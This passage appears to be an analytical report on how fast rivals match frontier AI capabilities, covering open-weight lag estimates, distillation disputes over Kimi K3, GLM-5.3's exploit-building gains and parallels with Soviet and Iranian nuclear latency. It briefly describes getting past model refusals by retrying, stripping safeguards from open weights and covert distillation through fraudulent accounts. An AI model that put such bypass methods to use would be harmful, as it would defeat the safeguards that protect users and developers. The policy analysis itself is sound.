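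In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Longterm Wiki's copy of the finding puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for models run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500. These models had up to about 40 billion parameters, a seventieth of Kimi K3's size. Epoch AI warned that the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

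Epoch AI's list of research through the end of October 2026 has no update to this finding, and it is hard to guess whether the lag has grown or shrunk. Methods for building good small models have improved, but much of the progress since August 2025 has been in long tasks that use many tokens, which a single gaming card processes slowly. In 2025, a home computer could roughly match the best models of a year earlier on exam questions, but that doesn't show that one can now do what the best agents did a year ago.

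Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use where the hardware is available. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A rival could run about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, which makes up for some of the weaker model's unreliability.

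### Errors in both directions

All of these lags begin when a closed model becomes available to outsiders, but laboratories usually have the model earlier. Raschka points out that they may already have reached the same scores with private models, and Epoch AI gives this as a reason its own figure may be too low. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of the delay between training and release. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, 114 days passed before Claude Fable 5 came out.

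A hedger never releases its system, so its head start begins when the system works. The estimated time until anyone can download an equivalent is the published lag plus the laboratory's delay before release. A published lag of four months and a delay of 114 days add up to almost eight months. This estimate assumes that the hedger's system is as good as the leading laboratories' private models. If it is only as good as the models they sell, only the published lag applies.

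Testers can also make the lag look too long. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, such as by adapting them to its tasks, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower. Private testers often rely on outside companies to host open-weight models, and a faulty installation can lower the scores without anyone noticing. Such faults may account for some of the 8 to 10 month lag on private benchmarks. They are less likely to explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own cloud servers and reproduced some of their developers' published scores to check for mistakes. Contamination can also make the lag look longer. OpenAI had access to part of one supposedly private mathematics benchmark, and any advantage it got from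 that would have made closed models seem to reach a given score earlier than they really did.

Tests done in the week of release also miss the later gains from further training that Ivanov estimated, which work in the rival's favor.

The lag also depends on which version of the closed model is compared. For their capability tests, CAISI and AISI used special versions of some American models with certain safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Ordinary customers can't get those versions, but anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals just by trying again. For someone with harmful aims and no access to the special versions, the lag may be shorter than four months, or the open-weight model may already be the better choice.

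*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a July 2026 paper on open-weight releases, separates the lag between release dates from the time a particular actor needs to get an adequate substitute by any route. A sophisticated state might buy access to a closed model, steal one, or make do with something slightly worse, and would then hardly notice the lag. A hospital's security team might need months after a release to get legal approval and install the model. AISI's figures measure only the lag between release dates, and the paper concludes that they don't show how long either actor is delayed.

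### Whether the lag is shrinking

Several sources report a trend, and they do not agree on its direction.

| Source | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI, cyber tests | 6 to 10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (models from April to June 2026) |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June 2026) |
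| Cloutier and colleagues, first leading model of each era | 8.5 months (reasoning models) | 4.8 or 6 months (agents) |
| Raschka, lag on release day | 4.3 months (January 2025) | 2.1 and 5.8 months (November and December 2026) |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the capability gap has narrowed since January 2025 and that closed models are now less than a year ahead. The threshold method shows the opposite trend over almost the same period. By that measure, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has since grown on both public and private benchmarks.

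Whether the lag appears to have shrunk by 2026 depends on which model the comparison starts with. yaroslavvb's widest lag is for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, less than a month before R1. The improvement since V3 is dramatic, but there may be none since R1. R1's own lag is also disputed. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model with an equal score. Cloutier and colleagues, using other benchmarks, don't consider the gap closed until DeepSeek's updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

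Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim, that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. They ran most of the benchmarks themselves and chose different ones for each era. That is a sensible way to deal with saturated benchmarks, but it leaves only three data points. The last depends on which closed model began the era of agents. If it was Claude Opus 4.5, open-weight models caught up in 4.8 months, a little over half the 8.5 months they took in the previous era. If it was GPT-5.2, they took 6 months, or about 70% as long. Cloutier and colleagues also measure how soon an open-weight model matches the first closed model of an era, by which time the leading labs have released better ones. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their composite score, but they still prefer Fable for their own work.

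AISI's comparison is probably the best evidence of a real narrowing, since it used the same 70 tasks to compare models over time. But its two ranges overlap, the 2026 result rests on two open-weight models, and AISI says it doesn't know whether the lag will change. CAISI's two reports don't establish a trend either. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind in the spring and GLM-5.2 was six months behind in the summer, but the GLM-5.2 results don't include ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek's weakest tests.

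The most recent lag is also always hard to know, because a lag can be measured only after an open-weight model has caught up, and gaps that are still open are left out. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match them. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a benchmark of exploit development, and Kimi K3 reached 32% in July. If open-weight models needed a year to close that gap, the lag would turn out to have been growing during the months when AISI reported it was shrinking.

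This evidence does not show whether the lag grew or shrank in 2025 and 2026, because estimates differ more between methods than they have changed within any one method. For autonomous work, most recent tests fit a lag of roughly 4 to 8 months between releases, with the longer end more likely for long tasks. The lag for a particular capability could be shorter or much longer.

The lag depends on whether developers choose to release their weights, as well as on what they can build. Z.ai initially offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios, and Epoch AI's data include several strong Alibaba models that outsiders can use only through the company's service. If the leading Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, the open-weight lag would begin to grow by a day every day, however quickly their own models improved. The longer lag would not help a hedger whose rival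 was one of those developers, because the rival could still use its own unreleased models.

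## Case reports of laboratories catching up

Individual cases show what a follower copied, what it had to rediscover and what it paid, which average lags leave out. They can prove that one developer caught up within a certain time, but they can't show how often followers succeed, because laboratories rarely announce that they failed to match a rival.

### GPT-2: the same cost, then almost none

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a paper but released only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

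Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, had already released their own version of the same size in August. They took the design from OpenAI's paper and adapted code that other researchers had written for a similar model. OpenAI had kept its training text private, so they followed the paper's description and collected similar text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

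Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, later estimated that training the original had cost about $43,000, so the two graduates saved nothing on computing. But they didn't need to do the research that had shown such a model was worth building, because OpenAI had announced its results. A hedger that wants to keep its head start may therefore have to hide what its system can do, as well as the system itself.

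Training GPT-2 became cheap later. In July 2024, Karpathy reproduced the full model in 24 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips for $672. In January 2026, he trained a model of similar ability on the same number of chips in about three hours for $73. The cost had fallen nearly 600-fold from $43,000 seven years earlier, or about 2.5× a year, through better hardware, software and data combined. This didn't widen access to GPT-2, because anyone had been able to download the weights since 2019.

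### R1: a published method and a misleading price

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company showed that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it hid the model's full reasoning and revealed little about the training. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025, with its weights and a paper explaining the method. Epoch AI found that R1 rivaled o1 at 30 times lower cost. Their prices differed by a similar factor, with DeepSeek charging $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI charging $60.

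DeepSeek knew that the approach worked but had to work out its own method. It trained its existing base model, V3, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made several attempts at each problem, and training strengthened the attempts that scored above the group's average. An experimental version called R1-Zero learned this way without seeing any worked solutions. Its score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added some worked examples and further training, partly to make the reasoning readable.

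Other developers could then skip most of this. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated during R1's development, to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to 47.0% on the competition, while training it on the examples brought it to 72.6%. For a small model, training on the examples worked better than repeating the reinforcement learning and took less compute. DeepSeek added that surpassing the teacher model might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

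Many commentators put the total cost at less than $6 million. That figure was for V3's final training run, which took 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 an hour, or $5.6 million. DeepSeek later put the additional training for R1 at $294,000. Neither number includes failed experiments, salaries or the price of the data center, so a rival starting from nothing would have needed far more than $6 million. But DeepSeek had also published V3's weights. A rival that started from those could skip the $5.6 million run and pay only for additional training like R1's, plus the staff and experiments needed to make it work.

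### GLM-5.3: new abilities from an old base

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, about two months after it released GLM-5.2. According to the company's launch post, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), "Scaling post-training is all we did". Both models have the same base and the same 753 billion parameters. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives these results, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison:

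| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| CyberGym (triggering known security flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed, out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 216 |

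The scores for building attacks more than doubled, while the exam score rose by about a seventh. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so 54.4% does not mean that the model completed half the attacks. Z.ai measured these scores itself, but outside tests also support a real improvement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model rose from 53 to 60 on Artificial Analysis' index, but that its general knowledge remained well below that of other top models. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

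Z.ai got these gains by giving the model more practice. It built a large and varied set of environments, simulated workspaces in which the model attempts a task and earns a reward if it succeeds. In one, the model had to find out why a training pipeline had slowed down, fix the problem and show that the results were no worse. Post-training has traditionally needed a lot of labor, but Z.ai had AI agents build many of the environments because its staff could not build enough by hand. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts.

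The model line's technical report, *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), describes another way to save chip time. Attempts at long tasks finish at very different times, so chips can sit idle while a training program waits for the slowest attempt. Z.ai separated generating attempts from training on them, so both can continue. It published this method, so rivals can use it too.

This case matters to a hedger because GLM-5.2's weights were already public. A rival could have downloaded them in June and started the same kind of training without doing its own pretraining, usually the stage that takes the most computing. Anyone who had judged the danger of those weights by GLM-5.2's scores would have been wrong within two months. Z.ai writes that the model's cyber capability developed faster than the company expected. A released model's test scores are therefore a lower limit on what a rival can get out of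 it.

It is much less clear whether many rivals could have done what Z.ai did. Z.ai had years of experience with this line of models and already owned the training software and environments. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, stresses that a developer can't obtain environments, or the infrastructure to run them at scale, by copying another model's answers. Z.ai's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 but only 3 that somebody has trained further. That 3 is a minimum, because companies can train their own versions without publishing them.

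Training environments may also become easier to get. Interconnects relays reports that American data companies are selling them to Chinese laboratories, in some cases perhaps the same ones that leading American laboratories use. According to the newsletter, the size of this market is unclear. If it is large, a hedger that buys training environments from outside suppliers may be sharing part of its method with its rivals.

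### Kimi K3 and the dispute over distillation

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and K3.1 Pro on October 23. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as K3 with substantially more post-training compute, used for reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot also replaced some of the model's attention layers so that processing long texts takes less compute.

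*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index at launch. Three leading closed models scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. K3.1 Pro placed lower in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users, where it was first among open-weight models but 13th overall.

American companies and officials say that Moonshot got this far partly by copying. In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many prompts and trains a "student" on the replies. In her testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) explains the appeal: a model's quality depends heavily on the amount of good training data, and this method produces such data automatically. If the teacher's reply to a prompt *x* is the series of tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, training changes the student's weights to reduce

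−Σ ln *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. This is the ordinary pretraining loss, applied to text that the teacher wrote. Replies that include the teacher's reasoning are the most valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the answer. A teacher can also grade the student's work or invent tasks for its reinforcement learning.

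Laboratories commonly use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about covertly distilling a competitor's model against its terms. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, which it said had targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed another 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI made a similar accusation on September 30.

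In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model while defending legitimate distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that three US security agencies later named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai, in a joint advisory. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

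Moonshot credits reinforcement learning and better training software for K3.1 Pro. China's Ministry of Commerce gives the fullest rebuttal, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It calls the accusations baseless, says many American companies have distilled Chinese models, and points out how little time passes between American releases and Chinese ones.

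The timing argument somewhat weakens the White House's version, because Claude Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before K3, which left little time to collect Fable 5's answers, train on them and test the result. It weakens Anthropic's version less, since most of the campaigns in Anthropic's September report targeted the older Opus models.

Several people with no obvious reason to defend Moonshot also doubt that copying explains K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that distillation can't explain away its performance. The Decoder reports that Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said much the same. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers objected that the US government had shown no evidence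 for its claims.

People arguing about this case often confuse whether Moonshot distilled with how much it gained. Anthropic's evidence of distillation is fairly detailed, though outsiders can't check its claim that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A large gain is plausible, because 23 million exchanges is almost 30 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. Anthropic also reports that fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected produced significant gains in its own experiments, but an experiment on another model can't show how much K3 gained.

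Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, takes a middle position that seems right to me. He thinks open-weight developers probably keep up in large part through constant distillation, but that distillation matters less as they use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns mainly from its own attempts. By August, after GLM-5.3, his newsletter no longer described distillation as the major factor.

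The months after February do not show whether Chinese laboratories needed to copy American models. American laboratories strengthened their defenses and Chinese models kept improving, but the defenses did not stop the copying. Anthropic describes laboratories finding new ways around each improvement, and they could also buy saved conversations from resellers. Semafor reports that OpenAI also had systems to prevent distillation, yet accused Moonshot of doing it on a wide scale. Even if a block had worked perfectly from September, Moonshot could still have trained K3.1 Pro on everything it had collected before then. A convincing test would compare two copies of one base model, one trained with the collected exchanges and one without, and only Moonshot could run it on K3.

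Keeping a system out of rivals' reach protects a hedger much less if Moonshot and Z.ai owe most of their progress to their own training rather than to distillation. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. That is consistent with restricted access protecting a model, but it doesn't show that rivals couldn't build something similar themselves.

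### Chips to run the model

K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, so it too needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a rival would need at least 18 of them just to hold the weights.

That barrier can fall quickly. GLM-5.3 has about a quarter as many parameters as K3, yet the two tied at 60 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use that August. Compressed in the same way, GLM-5.3 would fit on five H100s. Z.ai has also released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. noze describes software that runs GLM-5.2 with only about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk as needed, which considerably slows it.

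A rival that wants to run many agents at once needs speed. Z.ai's tests assumed that K3 produces about 40 tokens a second. An agent running K3.1 Pro at that rate all day would produce about 3.5 million tokens, which would cost about $35 at Moonshot's price of $10 per million. A thousand such agents would cost about $12.6 million a year, not counting charges for the text they read. That exceeds the budget of the $10 million rival in the earlier examples. A state could easily afford it, but would need to obtain its own chips if it did not want to depend on Moonshot's service.

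### The decision to publish

Followers who rely on open weights also need someone to keep publishing them. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a planned two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. That delay is short compared with the months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used the weights once they were released. Alibaba made a more lasting choice in November 2026 when it launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg.

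Moonshot tried a third approach, removing material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. But using only post-training, Z.ai more than doubled its model's scores for building attacks, so a capable group that downloaded K3.1 Pro could probably train back much of what Moonshot had left out.

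## The historical record of nuclear head starts

States have been catching up with one another in nuclear weapons since 1945, so historians can now compare what governments expected with what happened. AI laboratories have been catching up with one another for less than a decade.

### The American monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Its head start was then the time the Soviet Union still needed to build one. Guesses about that time varied widely. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American project, predicted 20 years, while President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one.

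The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, sent to President Truman in July 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. The American monopoly had lasted about 13 months after the memorandum, compared with the five years the analysts thought most likely. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the agency was still circulating the same two dates five days before the test.

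The forecast became less accurate with further study. In 1946 the analysts said only that a Soviet bomb would probably come between 1950 and 1953, and over the next two years they moved toward the later date. Soviet secrecy left them with little direct evidence, so they based their estimates on how long the American project had taken and treated uranium supply as the main constraint on the Soviet one.

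In a June 1947 report, analysts believed that the Soviets had, at best, a small pilot reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". The Soviets had a bomb about five months before that. Their whole project took slightly longer than the American one, so the analysts probably misjudged how far the Soviets had already come more than how fast they could work.

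The analysts were most mistaken about uranium. The United States had nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2%. The analysts did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. They did know that a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the shipments implied production of up to 60 tons of the metal a month. But the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys and concluded that the Soviets did not have enough ore for a project that size.

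Steury also criticizes the American timetable for leaving out the help the Soviets received. This help came from captured German scientists, published American reports, and documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Until at least 1950, the agency's analysts did not believe the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the project.

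It is less clear how much time the spying saved. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* quotes Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, as saying that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. But Fuchs's description gave them the confidence to try fewer approaches at once, which suggests it saved effort more than time. Knowing that a bomb was possible may have mattered more. The Soviet government funded a modest research effort before Hiroshima and made the bomb a top priority afterward. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 helped its imitators in much the same way.

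The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test only after it happened. Burr (2019) describes a report of abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific that Truman received on September 9, 1949, eleven days after the explosion. A hedger who was waiting to notice a rival's decision to build a bomb would have been four years late.

### Iran's breakout time

The United States had already built its weapon when it held its monopoly, whereas Iran is closer to a hedger. American intelligence concluded that Iran stopped its weapons program in late 2003, but Iran went on to expand its capacity to enrich uranium. Officials have estimated its latency many times, usually as "breakout time", the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

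Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Roughly,

breakout time = enrichment work remaining / (number of centrifuges × work each does per month)

A stock of partly enriched uranium shortens breakout time because much of the work is already done. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993 to reach 60% enrichment, and then only about 4 more to reach the 90% typical of weapons.

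Most of the breakout estimates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The first is the figure the Obama administration gave in public. The estimates for a finished bomb in 2025 and 2026 come from anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by Arab News, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*.

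| Period | Enough uranium for one bomb | Finished bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the 2015 agreement | 2 to 3 months | About 1 year |
| Under the agreement | At least 1 year | About 1 year |
| Spring 2022 | As little as 1 week | About 1 year |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | Probably less than 1 week | 3 to 6 months |
| After the strikes | No clear public estimate | 9 months to 1 year |

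The 2015 agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and capped its stock at 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. By these estimates, it lengthened breakout time at least fourfold but did not change the time to a finished bomb, because designing and building the weapon already took about a year and Iran could do that work while enriching uranium. The longer breakout time was still useful because Iran might have done the weapon work in secret beforehand, leaving only enrichment, which inspectors could watch.

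The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. It installed more and better centrifuges and enriched some of its uranium to 60%. State Department officials later said that even if Iran had gone back to the agreed limits, its breakout time would have been less than a year, because it had learned to run more sophisticated machines and would have kept that experience.

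Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear program in June 2025, and officials disagreed about how far the strikes had set it back. Fortune (2025) reported an early view in the Defense Intelligence Agency that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, the Pentagon settled on an estimate of one to two years, while Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years". CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* cites two outside experts, James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, who thought Iran could still build a weapon within a year.

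Some of these people were answering different questions. Rebuilding three large enrichment plants would take much longer than making one bomb from uranium that Iran already had. If Reuters' sources are right, the strikes added about six months to the time Iran needed for a bomb. Middle East Eye (2026) reports that two months of further war in 2026 did not change that estimate.

All of these figures are now hard to check because international inspectors withdrew after the 2025 strikes. The inspectors believe Iran still has about 441 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to up to 60%, and Iran's foreign minister has said the material is under rubble. The one-year breakout estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, though the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

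### Cheap machines and slow programs

Iran built its centrifuges during a long decline in the cost of enriching uranium. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered forty-four acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and make enough uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

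*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. The paper draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret British and American studies. Kemp therefore wants governments to put less effort into controlling technology and more into addressing the reasons states want a bomb.

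The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, emphasize that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which a state can't buy or download. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people can't fully write down, like the ability to ride a bicycle. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because problems that had looked like simple engineering turned out to be very hard.

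Later programs had more information to start from, but MacKenzie's dates show that they took longer:

| Country | Start of development | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |

Britain had trouble copying the American bomb even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, but they didn't know how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium, and they ended up filling gaps between the explosive charges with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

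These dates are weak evidence about skill alone. Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and most had less money than the United States or less reason to hurry. MacKenzie acknowledges this and declines to say how many months the design work takes. The first tests of the overseas programs also seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that tacit skill is decisive. Of the four countries that later went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, three did so faster than the United States had.

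Kemp and the two sociologists disagree less than they seem to, because Kemp writes mainly about making the uranium and they write mainly about turning it into a weapon. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp adds that a state has to know how to run a research program, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. Iraq had bought vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and much else from Western companies, but after about fifteen years it had neither enough uranium for a bomb nor a finished design. The evidence seems to support Dennis's view in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that missing skills slow a program down and make it fail more often but rarely stop it.

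Skills can also disappear. MacKenzie and Spinardi counted at most a few dozen fully experienced weapon designers in the United States in 1995, and the number was falling as people retired. Dennis says an excellent astrophysicist needs about ten years at a weapons laboratory to become a fully experienced designer. If a generation of designers died without training successors, others would have to relearn much of the work. Other skills are eventually built into machines. Copying DNA once depended on the one technician in a laboratory who could make the reaction work, but laboratories now buy a device that does it.

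### States that could have and didn't

Most states that learned to make the material for a bomb never built one. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists 31 countries that built at least one plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium between 1939 and 2012. Ten of them acquired nuclear weapons, which is similar to Whitlark and Mehta's result. Twenty-two of the 31 had at least one plant with a military purpose, so about a dozen started toward a bomb and then stopped.

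The number of countries operating such plants has stayed fairly constant since the early 1970s. According to Kemp, the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. If both are right, cheaper technology let many more states acquire the capability, but few did. Kemp thinks most states valued good relations with the United States and others more than a bomb. Export controls and inspections may also have deterred some, and we can't distinguish between these explanations by counting plants.

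Fuhrmann and Tkach also found that states with this capability but no bomb were nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a military dispute, other things being equal. They present this finding as preliminary, and the relationship may not be causal. Their count is also a poor guide to how soon a state could build a bomb, since a state counts even if it has only a single small laboratory plant. The count may be incomplete too, because 21 of the 31 countries built at least one plant covertly, and any plant that was never discovered is missing from it.

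### What carries over to AI

None of these writers discusses AI, so the comparison here is inferred from their work and the AI evidence above. The forecasting failure of 1949 applies fairly directly to AI. The analysts judged Soviet progress by the supply of uranium ore, much as a hedger might judge an AI rival's progress by its supply of chips. Iran's experience with better centrifuges also has a counterpart in AI, because a laboratory that accepts a limit on training keeps the knowledge it gained beforehand.

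AI models are much easier to copy than nuclear weapons, which limits the comparison. A second bomb needs as much uranium as the first, while a second copy of a model needs only storage and chips to run it. Inspectors can weigh uranium and a state can ship it abroad, but nobody can recall weights from everyone who has downloaded them. Soviet engineers still needed years of work after obtaining a stolen bomb design, whereas stolen weights already contain much of what a rival would otherwise have to learn by practice. Tacit skill still matters for improving a model, as Z.ai's training environments suggest, so it probably protects a lead in future systems better than a lead in an existing one.

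Large clusters of chips are the nearest thing AI has to fissile material. They are expensive, use a great deal of power and take months to build, so a government has some chance of noticing them. But the same chips can train a harmless chatbot or a dangerous agent, whereas uranium enriched to 90% is easy to distinguish from ordinary reactor fuel. A rival may also be able to rent the chips. Even enrichment can be hard to monitor. Oak Ridge was easy to see from the air, but Kemp considers a secret centrifuge plant enormously difficult to detect. If training became efficient enough to fit in an ordinary data center, watching for giant ones would no longer give much warning.

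A hedger might also lose its own skills. Its stored weights will not decay, but the engineers who know how to run the system safely may leave, and new ones can't get much practice while it stays switched off. The hedger's latency would then grow while its rival's shrank.

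## What defenders have done with a temporary lead

Even a shrinking head start gives its holder some time to prepare. But the spread of AI capabilities suggests that any defense relying on others lacking a given capability is temporary. That capability gets cheaper until many actors can afford it, and nobody can take it back once it has spread.

The evidence on training costs supports the first premise, although it doesn't give a date. The second premise is most clearly true of open-weight models, because their release can't be undone, while the developer of a closed model can still cut off customers' access.

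But the argument shows only that rivals eventually obtain equally capable systems. Suppose the planners in the earlier example use their head start to find and fix a flaw in the software that runs their country's power stations. A rival that obtains an equally capable system a year later can't attack through that flaw. If the planners had instead relied on the rival being unable to find the flaw, their protection would have ended when the rival caught up.

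After fixing the flaws one model finds, a defender has to search again with each stronger model, ideally before attackers have one like it. Programmers keep adding code, and a better model may find flaws that an earlier one missed. According to heise online's *271 Firefox flaws closed thanks to Mythos AI*, searches with Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 22 security flaws in version 148 of the Firefox browser, and Mythos Preview then helped the browser's makers find 271 in version 150.

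### The case for using the time

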